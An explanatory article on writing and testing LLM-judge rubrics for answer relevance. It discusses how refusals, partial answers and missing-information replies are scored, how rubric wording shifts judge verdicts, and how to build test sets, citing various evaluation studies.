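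A team can also reserve one score for refusals. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) uses a scale on which a correct answer without irrelevant content gets 2, a useful answer that may contain some gets 1, "I don't know" gets 0, and a reply that doesn't answer the question at all gets −1. Each reply's score separates refusals from off-topic answers, but the average loses the distinction, because one reply at 1 and one at −1 average 0, the same as two refusals.

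### Scale points and examples

So far, nothing in the rubric fixes the half answer at exactly 0.5. Describing each point does:

> 1: supplies everything the question asks for. 0.5: supplies at least one part, but not all. 0: supplies no part.

Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only the top and bottom of a five-point scale worked about as well as describing all five points. Removing the criteria completely did more harm, lowering GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.666 to 0.591. Describing the middle point is still worthwhile on a relevance scale, because people are most likely to disagree there and one extra line barely lengthens the rubric.

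Examples help most when they contrast replies that have similar wording but different labels. "The app doesn't work offline" answers a question about offline use, while "The manual doesn't mention offline use" is a missing-information statement. Among the six refund replies, such a pair mainly makes the scores of the two missing-information statements more consistent.

Examples help modestly. When Rao and Callison-Burch added five graded examples to a prompt for marking chemistry answers, accuracy on 819 decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong. Their toolkit balances the verdicts among the examples so that the judge doesn't infer that one verdict is more common.

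Examples and detailed instructions can also make a judge harsher. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models decide whether answers to difficult questions matched a reference answer. Longer prompts with more examples hardly changed accuracy, but a larger share of the errors were correct answers that the judge rejected. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

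Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend keeping prompts minimal. That is good advice when the judge can already do the task, as it probably can when comparing an answer with a reference. A relevance judge needs more instruction because it has to apply a less familiar rule, that a polite and honest reply can deserve 0. The added detail may make the judge too strict, so the examples should include hedged and partial answers that earn credit.

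### Truth and style

The last clause states what the judge should leave out:

> Ignore whether the response is true. Ignore its length, tone, formatting and confidence.

On a literal reading, this changes none of the six scores. It stops a judge from marking down the direct answer because a 30-day refund period seems implausible, and it keeps the answer "14 days on monthly plans, 60 days on annual plans" at 1 even though the second figure is wrong.

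Like people, LLM judges let one quality affect their score for another, a tendency called the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges with two human raters on each of two sets of essays and found that no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two raters. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two judges separated four criteria about as sharply as experts did, and far more sharply than crowd workers. These judges gave a score for each quality, whereas a judge that returns only a relevance score has nowhere else to record that a reply is false or badly written.

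Length can have a large effect on scores. *Beyond Recall* gave seven judges a perfect answer followed by generic padding, using a short rubric that didn't mention length. Three Claude models gave it 5 out of 5, GPT-4o averaged 3.35, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.20. A team that wants to penalise padding should do so in a separate score.

### The falsity clause in TruLens

The TruLens rubric gives a "confidently FALSE" reply 0, although Snowflake's own definition of relevance excludes correctness. If a confident, wrong reply covers the whole question, one criterion gives it the maximum of 3 and another gives it 0, with no rule for which takes priority.

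The score depends on what the judge knows. A reply that names Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably get 0, while the reply with the invented 60-day refund period will probably get 3. The average relevance score then partly measures the judge's general knowledge, and it can change when the team switches judge models. A true reply about a recent event may also look false to a judge trained before it happened. The word "confidently" is also a problem, because "It might be Sydney" could escape the penalty.

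TruLens already measures groundedness separately. A team that measures only relevance might still want the clause, because it catches some obvious falsehoods without extra work, but that team could instead add a field for suspected factual errors.

Snowflake's benchmark was poorly suited to revealing the conflict because it used shuffled answers. If a question asks for a city and the shuffled answer is a different city, the answer is wrong but relevant under Snowflake's definition, yet the benchmark counts it as irrelevant. On such items, the falsity clause would improve a judge's results by making the judge depart from the definition, so the rubric should omit it.

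The same prompt has a smaller inconsistency. Its criteria refer to a "PROMPT" and a "RESPONSE", but it labels the texts that follow "QUESTION" and "CONTEXT". A capable judge can probably work out which is which, but using one name for each text is safer.

### Langfuse's rubric

Langfuse's published prompt already contains most of these clauses. The judge must fail partial answers, refusals and answers to a related question, and ignore style, length and factual correctness. It returns true-or-false values for relevance and refusal, and one sentence of reasoning. Only one of the six refund replies, the direct answer, passes.

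This is a good starting point. A team can read it in under a minute, and each rule covers a case that judges might otherwise score differently. But several of its choices are open to dispute.

The rubric doesn't define the refusal field. Its rules mention "I don't know", but a judge might not count a statement that the help pages lack the information as a refusal. Such statements get the same pair of values as the refusal if the judge counts them as refusals, and the same pair as the billing reply if it doesn't. Replacing the field with a label solves both problems.

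The order of the output is also questionable. The judge gives its verdict first and its reasoning last, so the reasoning can help a developer audit the verdict but can't inform it. The sample code also records whatever the two fields contain, even if the judge marks a reply as both relevant and a refusal, a contradiction that a simple check would catch.

The most debatable choice is failing partial answers. Langfuse argues that a relevance metric should catch an answer to only half of a two-part question, and suggests recording partial coverage as a separate category. Failing these answers is reasonable for an alarm, but the half answer gives a customer on a monthly plan the period they need, and a binary score treats it like the billing reply. A team that turned 20 off-topic answers into half answers would see no improvement in its score. Strands Agents scores a partial answer 0.5, which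 is also its pass mark, so the half answer passes there but fails at Langfuse. With a separate "partial answer" label, a team can count such replies as passes or failures.

### Two scores or three

Langfuse prefers pass-or-fail scores in general because a team has to define what is acceptable to use them, while the difference between a 3 and a 4 depends on "the judge's mood". Chen and colleagues provide some support for this, citing work in which breaking graded rubrics into yes-or-no criteria improved agreement between raters.

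In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time on the four graded ones. That comparison exaggerates the advantage of a binary score because exact matches are easier with two options, and the judge was within one step of the reference in 85% to 93% of the graded cases. In addition, the yes-or-no criterion was about factual accuracy, while the graded ones covered vaguer qualities such as helpfulness.

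The evidence against binary scales also has problems. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (2024) found that most judges agreed with themselves less on binary scales than on plain numerical ones, but it tested models that are now old. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) converted verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1 into two levels and found almost no correlation between the judges' old and new rankings. It recommends keeping three levels. But the conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, so a judge gained accuracy by answering 0.5. This shows that a bad conversion can ruin a ranking, which is a reason to store the original label.

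A graded scale should probably be short. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and judges agreed most closely with people on the 0 to 5 scale. It didn't test scales with two or three levels. *PersistBench* (2026) got the best agreement between judges with a five-point scale when rating the severity of safety failures, but used a three-point scale where the outcomes were failure, partial success and success.

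A reply can supply all, some or none of what the question asks for, so three levels are a sensible default for scoring answer relevance. Adding a score of 0.75 would require a rule for when to assign it, and few teams have a use for the extra level.

### One call or two

The best evidence on whether to request the label and the score together or in separate calls comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). Three inexpensive judges made about 5,000 decisions twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with a single call for all the criteria that applied to a text.

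Separate calls and a single call were equally accurate in 16 of 27 comparisons, in that any difference was probably within five points. Seven comparisons were inconclusive. Separate calls were clearly more accurate in two of the remaining four, and a single call in the other two. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much overall. One set of medical chatbot replies averaged two criteria per reply, the closest match to a label and a score, and all three judges were about equally accurate on it either way.

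*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change when other criteria are present. With only three criteria, three Qwen3 models gave the same full set of verdicts for 41% of replies whether they judged the criteria together or separately, although repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time. When analyzing a later criterion, the judge also drew on its analyses of earlier ones.

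However, a changed verdict isn't necessarily worse. On medical conversations, the largest Qwen3 model agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83.0% of verdicts when it judged criteria separately and 81.5% when it judged them together. The smallest model agreed more often when it judged them together.

In a relevance rubric, the score should follow from the label, so the better default is one call in which the judge gives the label before the score. A second call is worth adding when it needs different material, such as the help pages for a groundedness score, or when a team already has a well-tested non-answer judge, as Katsis and colleagues did.

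### A complete rubric

The rubric below combines the clauses with the six labels and gives non-answers a score of zero. Its examples use a different question from the one about refunds, so a team can test the rubric on the refund replies without having shown the judge their correct labels.

> You will receive a QUESTION, any earlier messages it depends on, and a RESPONSE. Judge how far the RESPONSE supplies what the QUESTION asks for.
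>
> **Step 1.** List each thing the QUESTION asks for. Next to it, copy the words in the RESPONSE that supply it, or write "none".
>
> **Step 2.** Choose the first label that fits the whole RESPONSE, and give its score.
>
> - answer (1): supplies everything the QUESTION asks for.
> - partial_answer (0.5): supplies at least one part, but not all.
> - clarifying_question (0): supplies no part and asks for a detail needed to answer.
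> - missing_information (0): supplies no part and states that the information is unavailable.
> - refusal (0): supplies no part, and declines to answer or refers the user elsewhere.
> - off_topic (0): supplies no part and makes claims about something else.
>
> **Rules**
>
> - Sharing a subject with the QUESTION, or repeating its words, earns nothing.
> - A RESPONSE that only declines scores 0 even when declining was right. The score records whether the user got an answer, not whether the RESPONSE behaved well.
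> - "No" or "none" supplies an answer if it settles the QUESTION.
> - If a RESPONSE expresses doubt but still gives an answer, score the answer as if the doubt were absent.
> - Ignore truth, length, tone and formatting. Extra material doesn't lower the score.
>
> **Examples** for the QUESTION "Does the app work offline, and which phones does it support?"
>
> - "Yes, and it runs on iPhone and Android." answer, 1
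> - "I think it does, but probably only on iPhones." answer, 1
> - "The app doesn't work offline." partial_answer, 0.5
> - "Which version of the app do you have?" clarifying_question, 0
> - "The manual doesn't mention offline use." missing_information, 0
> - "I can't give advice about phones." refusal, 0
> - "You can change the app's language under Settings." off_topic, 0

For the half answer about refunds, the judge should return:

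```json
{
  "parts": [
    {"asked_for": "the refund policy",
     "supplied_by": "within 14 days of payment on a monthly plan"},
    {"asked_for": "whether it differs for annual plans",
     "supplied_by": "none"}
  ],
  "label": "partial_answer",
  "score": 0.5
}
```

Each label has only one possible score, so the software should reject any output whose label and score don't match. A team whose tools accept labels can drop the score field and look up the number in code. To exclude non-answers from the average, a team replaces the 0 with "not applicable" for the refusal and missing_information labels, in both the definitions and the examples.

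| Reply | What it supplies | Label | Score | Score if the team excludes non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer: 14 days on monthly plans, 30 on annual plans | Both parts | answer | 1 | 1 |
| Half answer: 14 days on monthly plans | The policy for monthly plans | partial_answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Off-topic answer about monthly billing | Nothing | off_topic | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal to discuss refunds | Nothing | refusal | 0 | Not applicable |
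| True statement that the help pages don't cover annual plans | Nothing | missing_information | 0 | Not applicable |
| The same statement when the page exists | Nothing | missing_information | 0 | Not applicable |

The last two rows are identical because the judge doesn't see the help pages, so telling them apart requires an answerability label on the question.

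## How much the wording of a rubric moves scores

Two people who set out to write the same relevance rubric would choose different words, order the score levels differently and pick different examples. Ideally, a judge would give each reply the same score under both versions. Rubric-induced bias is a systematic shift in scores caused by the rubric's wording or layout when the replies stay the same.

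### Wrong criteria, equivalent wordings and repeated runs

Three different problems can produce a wrong or unstable score. A team can test for each of them on a fixed set of replies.

A rubric can state the wrong criterion. If it reads "How related is the response to the question?", a perfectly consistent judge would give a refusal full marks every time. Repeating the run would not reveal the error, so the team has to compare the judge's scores with those of people who know what the rubric should measure. A bad rubric can be worse than none, as in an experiment cited by Chen and colleagues, where carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark for judges from 55.6% to 42.9%.

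Equivalent wordings produce different scores. "Supplies at least one part, but not all" and "supplies some of what the question asks for, but not everything" mean the same thing. To test whether the judge treats them alike, the team scores the same replies with each wording and counts how many scores change.

**The judge's verdicts vary between runs, even when the prompt is the same.** The team can measure this variation by sending the identical prompt again. It doesn't disappear at temperature 0, the setting that minimizes randomness in the model's output. Weng and colleagues sent each prompt three times at temperature 0, and pairs of runs disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

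A simple comparison of two wordings includes this random variation, so it has to come off:

excess flips = verdicts that change between wordings − verdicts that change between identical runs

When GPT-5.4-mini was the judge, each kind of rewording changed roughly 7% to 9% of all verdicts, but 6.8% also changed between identical runs. Subtracting that 6.8% leaves an excess of only 1.1 percentage points for equivalent rewordings. Without this subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of the study's four main judges.

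The subtraction can make a very noisy judge appear insensitive to wording, because a judge that often disagrees with itself has little agreement left to lose when the wording changes. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) therefore don't interpret the result for any judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

They also withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, in part because one reworded instruction had swapped the meanings of yes and no. That error inflated the measured effect of wording for every judge, so evaluators need to check that two wordings mean the same thing before attributing a difference in scores to the judge.

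A test of a rewording should report the change in the average score as well as the share of scores that changed, because the share doesn't measure direction. If a rewording raises 10 scores out of 100 and lowers another 10 by the same amount, 20% of scores change but the average stays the same. If it raises all 20, the average rises, and only this second case is a bias in the sense used here.

Accuracy can hide changes in the same way, because a judge can reverse many verdicts in opposite directions and keep the same accuracy, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, compared 90 prompts by how well their labels matched human ones, so their comparison could miss such reversals.

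### Order, score labels and reference answers

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges score replies from four benchmarks on a five-point scale. The standard prompt described the levels from 1 to 5, used ordinary numerals and contained no reference answer. The researchers then changed one of these features at a time. The table shows the share of scores that changed on the largest benchmark (2,780 replies).

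| Judge | Levels from 5 to 1 | Levels in random order | Letters E to A | Roman numerals | Reference answer worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |

Most of these changes were small. When the rubric listed the levels from 5 to 1, the GPT-4o scores that changed moved by 1.2 points on average, so a typical change was one point, such as from 3 to 4. Some of the changes were random, but there is no way to tell how many because the study ran each prompt only once.

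The new scores were not necessarily worse. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on this benchmark from 0.567 to 0.584. Using letters for the levels lowered it from 0.567 to 0.563 but raised DeepSeek-V3's from 0.534 to 0.541. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional layouts such as these, but the gains are small and depend on the judge, so a team has little reason to adopt one without testing it first.

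Unlike a change in wording, a reference answer gives the judge new information. A reference worth full marks generally brought the judge's scores closer to human scores. But when the reference was worth 1 to 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the reply a score close to the reference's.

Example replies in a rubric may affect scores similarly. The study began after its researchers added one example of a 4-point reply to a prompt for judging a financial advice assistant, and the scores of unrelated replies shifted. They give no figures for this, but it is a reason to rescore old replies after adding an example, even one that covers a rare case.

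Changing the order of the labels can also change what the rubric means. If the judge must choose the first label that fits, reversing the list changes the label for a refusal that adds an irrelevant fact from "refusal" to "off-topic". The judge would be following the rubric correctly, so the change wouldn't be evidence of bias.

### Rewording a safety judge's prompt

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the largest swings. Six models replied to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then classified every reply as harmful or not, using each of 12 prompts.

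Zhang wrote 12 judge prompts, all with the same definition of harm. The prompts varied in whether the judge was to assess the reply claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether it was given an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three versions that differed only in phrasing. For example, one persona was a "senior AI safety evaluator" and another a "seasoned content safety specialist".

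| Model that wrote the replies | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest swing from surface wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

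DeepSeek V3's harmful rate varied by 24.2 points across the 12 prompts, and surface wording alone could move it by 20.1 points. The wording could also change which of two models looked safer. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% versus 5.8%) but a lower rate under another (15.0% versus 16.8%).

Zhang ran each prompt only once, but random variation is unlikely to explain swings this large. Random changes would mostly cancel out over 400 replies, and the third version in each group produced the highest rate for most models. It is harder to know which prompt was right, because no humans labelled the replies.

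Most of the movement came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 for any other category. Whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text counts as harmful is debatable, and the shared definition evidently didn't settle it. In the harassment category, the judge found no harmful replies under any prompt, so the unchanged rate there is weak evidence of stability.

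### Changes in meaning and changes in layout

A judge whose scores stay the same when its rubric is reworded isn't necessarily good, because the scores of a judge that ignored its rubric wouldn't change either. Weng and colleagues tested whether judges change their verdicts when the rubric's meaning changes and keep them when only the wording does, as a good judge should.

The change in meaning was a switch from a strict to a lenient safety policy for judging records of AI agents' actions. For the changes in wording, a language model restructured a policy's sentences, replaced words with synonyms, or moved the exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same meaning. The table gives excess flips for the rewrites and the full share of changed verdicts in the other two columns.

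| Judge | Strict to lenient | Sentences restructured | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

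A negative figure means the rewrite changed fewer verdicts than an identical run did. Moving the exceptions produced 6% to 9% excess flips in three of the four smaller judges. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model that the researchers added as a check, had no excess flips.

In Weng and colleagues' results, switching to the lenient policy changed several times as many verdicts as moving the exceptions did. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". The smaller effect of moving the exceptions still matters to a team comparing two systems only a few points apart.

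Between 18% and 43% of the flips in the four smaller judges occurred after an equivalent rewrite of the policy, on records whose correct verdict was not in dispute. In one record, an agent correctly refused an obviously illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe in every run under the original policy, but safe once the exceptions were moved to the front, although none of them applied. The rewrite seems to have corrected the verdict, so a verdict that flips may have been wrong originally.

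Changing the order of the levels altered 46% of Qwen3-8B's scores but 24% of GPT-4o's, and moving exceptions had no effect on GPT-5.6-sol. Chen and colleagues' claim that replacing the judge doesn't remove biases that come from the structure of the prompt therefore looks too strong. But a judge that is stable under one rubric may not be stable under another. GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest excess flips of the four smaller judges under the main policy and the most under a second one.

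### Tests with relevance judges

A few experiments concern relevance, though of passages in a search engine rather than answers. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) kept the rubric the same and changed only the tone of the text around it, from "Don't waste my time with explanations" to extreme politeness. They had eight LLM judges score passages from 0 to 3 and compared the scores with those of human assessors.

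Most judges' scores barely changed with the politeness of the prompt. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored passages an average of 0.54 points higher than people did when the prompt was neutral. Rude and very polite prompts both made it stricter, and its agreement with people (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) rose from 0.43 to 0.48. Zhang and Li interpret this as a change in leniency, not an improvement in judgement. If the human assessors had been more generous, the same change would have lowered the agreement.

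A uniform change in leniency moves the average score but doesn't change the order of the items. Tone therefore had little effect on the quality of the search rankings, which changed by at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single phrase could still lower a judge's agreement with people. One very polite version lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement from 0.45 to 0.27, while two equally polite versions did not.

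*JudgeSense* includes a task in which 25 judges choose the more relevant of two passages. Rewording the instruction reduced agreement on this and the other three tasks, by far the most when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Coherence remained the least stable task even on a two-level scale, so the number of levels can't be the whole explanation. Coherence is also vague, and a judge has to fill in whatever the instruction leaves open.

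*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), an audit of how judges handle the direction of a scoring scale, gives similar evidence. On news summaries, six of seven judges lost most on coherence or relevance and least on consistency, which a judge can check against the original article. Relevance in a summary means choosing the important content, which differs from answer relevance, but the result is still a reason to keep the rubric step where the judge copies out the words that supply each part of the answer.

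### Why judges confuse criteria

Even with a stable, well-worded rubric, a relevance judge can let another quality affect the score, which is called the halo effect. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in their paper on natural language generation (NLG), *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, by damaging texts in one specific way at a time and checking which scores fell. They used 18 kinds of damage and 11 criteria, with GPT-3.5 as the main judge.

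Spelling mistakes lowered the grammar score by 3.65 points on average, as they should, but they also lowered the informativeness score by 0.61. Factual contradictions affected unrelated scores much more. In one summary, the researchers changed a statement that other tablet brands were better than Apple to say that Apple was the best. Such changes lowered the score for avoiding contradictions by 3.68 points and the grammar score by 2.78, although the grammar was fine. GPT-4 was better at detecting the intended damage but worse at ignoring it when scoring unrelated criteria.

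The confusion between criteria remained when Hu and colleagues gave the judge an empty criterion. This suggests that the judge relies on a general idea of good writing learned in training, which a named criterion adjusts but doesn't replace. The judges' written explanations also mentioned qualities the prompt hadn't asked about. Telling the judges to rely only on the given criterion brought "only slight and unstable improvements", so clauses such as "Ignore truth, length, tone and formatting" may also do little.

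These judges are several generations old, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, still lists the mixing of fluency and relevance among their common faults. In *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues altered stories to exploit the halo effect. DeepSeek-R1's score rose by at least half a point for 34% of the altered stories, compared with 8% in a test without the alterations. The effect was weaker in role-playing dialogues, where the rubric had the judge deduct points for specific faults and assess each quality independently.

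More detail in the rubric may make scores more consistent without stopping judges from confusing relevance with other qualities, such as by consistently marking down a relevant answer for bad spelling. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), detailed criteria made judges' scores of chatbot conversations considerably more consistent. Hu and colleagues found that longer definitions hardly changed their judges' behaviour, though the scores for different criteria became somewhat less alike.

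Whether LLM judges or people mix up criteria more depends heavily on the statistical method. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the same human raters had halo scores of 0 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another, a difference large enough to reverse the comparison with the LLM judges.

The *Curse of Knowledge* experiments also show why a rubric needs testing on more than one kind of reply. Adding a rubric raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 3.3 points on ordinary pairs of replies but lowered it by 0.1 points when the weaker reply had been altered to exploit the rubric. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose by 0.4 points on the ordinary pairs and fell by 2.2 on the altered ones. Editing a rubric can also shift the judge's preferences on other data even when the edited rubric passes a benchmark check.

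### What carries over to answer relevance

The percentages in these studies don't predict how much a relevance score will change. Most come from safety verdicts or ratings of general quality, and a change from "safe" to "unsafe" isn't comparable to a change from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale. Equivalent wordings will probably still produce different relevance scores most often for replies that the rubric leaves open to argument, as with copyright in HarmBench.

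Among the refund replies, the scores for the direct answer and the off-topic reply about monthly billing should therefore change little with the rubric's wording. The scores for the half answer and the missing-information statement are more likely to change. The position of the rule about refusals may matter too, because the rule works like an exception to what judges normally reward, and three of the judges in the policy study handled exceptions badly. Judges can also confuse safety with relevance when scoring refusals, and raise a refusal's relevance score because it is cautious.

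No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of the refusal clause by scoring the same refusals with and without a sentence such as "A response that only declines to answer scores 0" and subtracting the variation between identical runs. Until a team tests its own rubric this way, any estimate of how many points that sentence changes scores by is a guess.

The nearest evidence comes from *Beyond Recall*, which kept the rubric fixed while the refusals varied. On its scale of 1 to 5, refusals should have received 1 but averaged 1.27. Their average ranged from 1.14 with Claude Sonnet as the judge to 1.41 with Claude Opus. Some judges gave 2 or 3 to refusals that recited related facts or named the missing information, and one such refusal averaged 2.80. *Beyond Recall* reports that the rubric treated questions such as "Are you asking about X or Y?" as engaged responses, a problem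 that the label for clarifying questions fixes.

Asking for a label may be more stable than asking for a grade, but the evidence is mixed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found relatively high agreement between judges on whether a reply to a request about violence was a refusal, probably because a refusal is easy to see. In *MARO* (2026), a test of question answering over Korean policy reports, the judge's "abstention_correct" field matched people's verdicts on refusals in only 45 of 80 cases. The field's name suggests that it recorded whether the reply was right to decline, not whether it declined. If so, the low agreement may be due more to a wrong criterion than to an unreliable judge.

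Even a small effect on the scores of non-answers could distort a comparison, because it wouldn't affect every system equally. Suppose that under one wording, the judge gives 0 to Assistant A's 20 off-topic answers and to Assistant B's 20 missing-information statements, so both score 80%. Under an equivalent wording, it gives 0.5 to half of the missing-information statements. Assistant B now scores 85% and Assistant A still scores 80%, although neither assistant's answers have changed.

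## Testing the rubric before using it

A test must include non-answers to show whether a judge follows the rubric's rule about them. TruLens's relevance rubric gives refusals the lowest score, but Snowflake's published test of it contains no refusals, so a judge that gave every refusal the highest score could have produced the same results.

### A benchmark without refusals

Half of the question-answer pairs in Snowflake's HotpotQA test were true matches, and half were shuffled mismatches. Snowflake doesn't publish the counts, but its figures fit a test with 200 pairs of each kind, or a multiple of that. The table uses those inferred counts.

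| | Original prompt | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| True matches accepted | 121 of 200 | 131 of 200 |
| Mismatches accepted | 0 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| Precision | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Recall | 0.605 | 0.655 |
| F1 | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.605 | 0.650 |

Precision is the share of accepted pairs that were true matches, and recall is the share of true matches that the judge accepted. F1 combines the two:

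F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

After optimisation, the judge judged 330 of 400 pairs correctly (82.5%). Chance agreement is 50% because half the pairs are true matches, so kappa is 0.325 / 0.5, or 0.65. Snowflake reports 0.605 for the optimised judge, but that value fits the original prompt and is probably a mistake.

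Snowflake optimised the prompt with TextGrad, software in which a language model criticises a prompt's results and proposes edits. Snowflake first looks for a measure on which the judge does badly, then has TextGrad penalise that kind of error. The original judge had rejected 79 true matches and accepted no mismatches, so all its errors were false negatives. TextGrad added the sentence "Be cautious of false negatives, as they are heavily penalized."

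A more lenient judge does well on this test because it gains ten true matches for one mismatch it wrongly accepts. If the test had included refusals, leniency might have hurt its results more.

### Replies of every type to the same questions

*GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) is a better model for a test set. It has 144 tests for judges of RAG systems, 16 for each of nine questions, with slight changes to the reply and the documents. One reply correctly says that the documents contain no answer, and another says so wrongly. Others add related or unrelated facts to such a statement, and one contains only irrelevant facts. Since the question stays the same across each set of 16, a judge can't pass by recognising which questions tend to get refusals.

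A support team can do the same with 100 real questions that its help pages answer. It can produce most of the replies by changing what the assistant receives:

- For direct answers, it supplies the right help page.
- For off-topic answers, it supplies a related but wrong page, such as the one on monthly billing.
- For missing-information statements, it withholds the page.
- For refusals, it adds an instruction not to discuss the subject.

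Someone has to read the generated answers, because an assistant given the wrong page may decline instead of going off topic. If the assistant rarely produces half answers, hedged answers or clarifying questions, the team should write them itself. It should also add real non-answers from its logs, because a single instruction tends to produce refusals with similar wording, such as "I'm not able to discuss refunds", and these test the judge only on that wording.

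The test set needs separate replies to questions that the documents really can't answer. *RefusalBench* lists public sources of such questions, including SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension set whose passages sometimes lack the answer, and FalseQA, whose questions rest on false assumptions. If customers make dangerous requests, the test set also needs proper refusals of those requests, because that is where a judge is most likely to deviate from the rubric.

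The finished set shouldn't be so easy that a crude rule can pass it. Bellibatlu and colleagues check this for their benchmark, *JudgeSense*, by testing rules that involve no understanding. One rule, choosing whichever passage shares more words with the query, was right 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For a refusal test, the obvious crude rule is to fail any reply containing "can't", "not able" or "don't cover". If that rule gets nearly everything right, the set needs more direct answers that contain these phrases, such as "You can't get a refund after 14 days".

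### Labels from two people

Two people should independently label every reply using the rubric's labels, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They then discuss the replies they labeled differently. If they can't settle a disagreement by reading the rubric, the rubric lacks a rule. Adding it now is easier than arguing later about whether the judge was wrong.

Human labels contain mistakes too. In the GroUSE study by Muller and colleagues, people passed 98% of the answer relevance tests, compared with 92% for GPT-4, the best LLM judge in the study. If a judge's scores differ from the agreed labels on a few replies, the labels may be wrong, and somebody should reread those replies.

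Before editing the rubric, the team should set aside half of the questions, with all their replies, for a final test. Otherwise the rubric may end up fitted to the replies its author has read. *GroUSE* includes 16 extra tests for developing prompts, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* kept the 25 examples in its judge's prompt separate from the 100 labelled pairs used for testing. Snowflake checks proposed edits on a separate portion of the data but calculates its final results on the whole data set. Its results for the relevance judge therefore probably include examples that helped shape the prompt.

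### Agreement of 95% with most refusals passed

Suppose people label 1,000 replies from live traffic, and a judge marks each one as relevant or not relevant.

| Type, according to people | Replies | Judge: relevant | Judge: not relevant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 900 | 895 | 5 | 99.4% |
| Off-topic answer | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| Refusal | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

The judge agrees with people on 95% of 1,000 replies, yet it passes 80% of the refusals. Refusals make up only 5% of the replies, so a judge that passed all of them could still reach 95% agreement.

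The other common measures also look good. Precision is 95.2%, recall is 99.4%, F1 is 97.3%, and kappa is 0.66, slightly higher than the TruLens judge's on HotpotQA. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* warns that kappa can also mislead in the other direction, since it can be low when one label is rare even though the raters nearly always agree.

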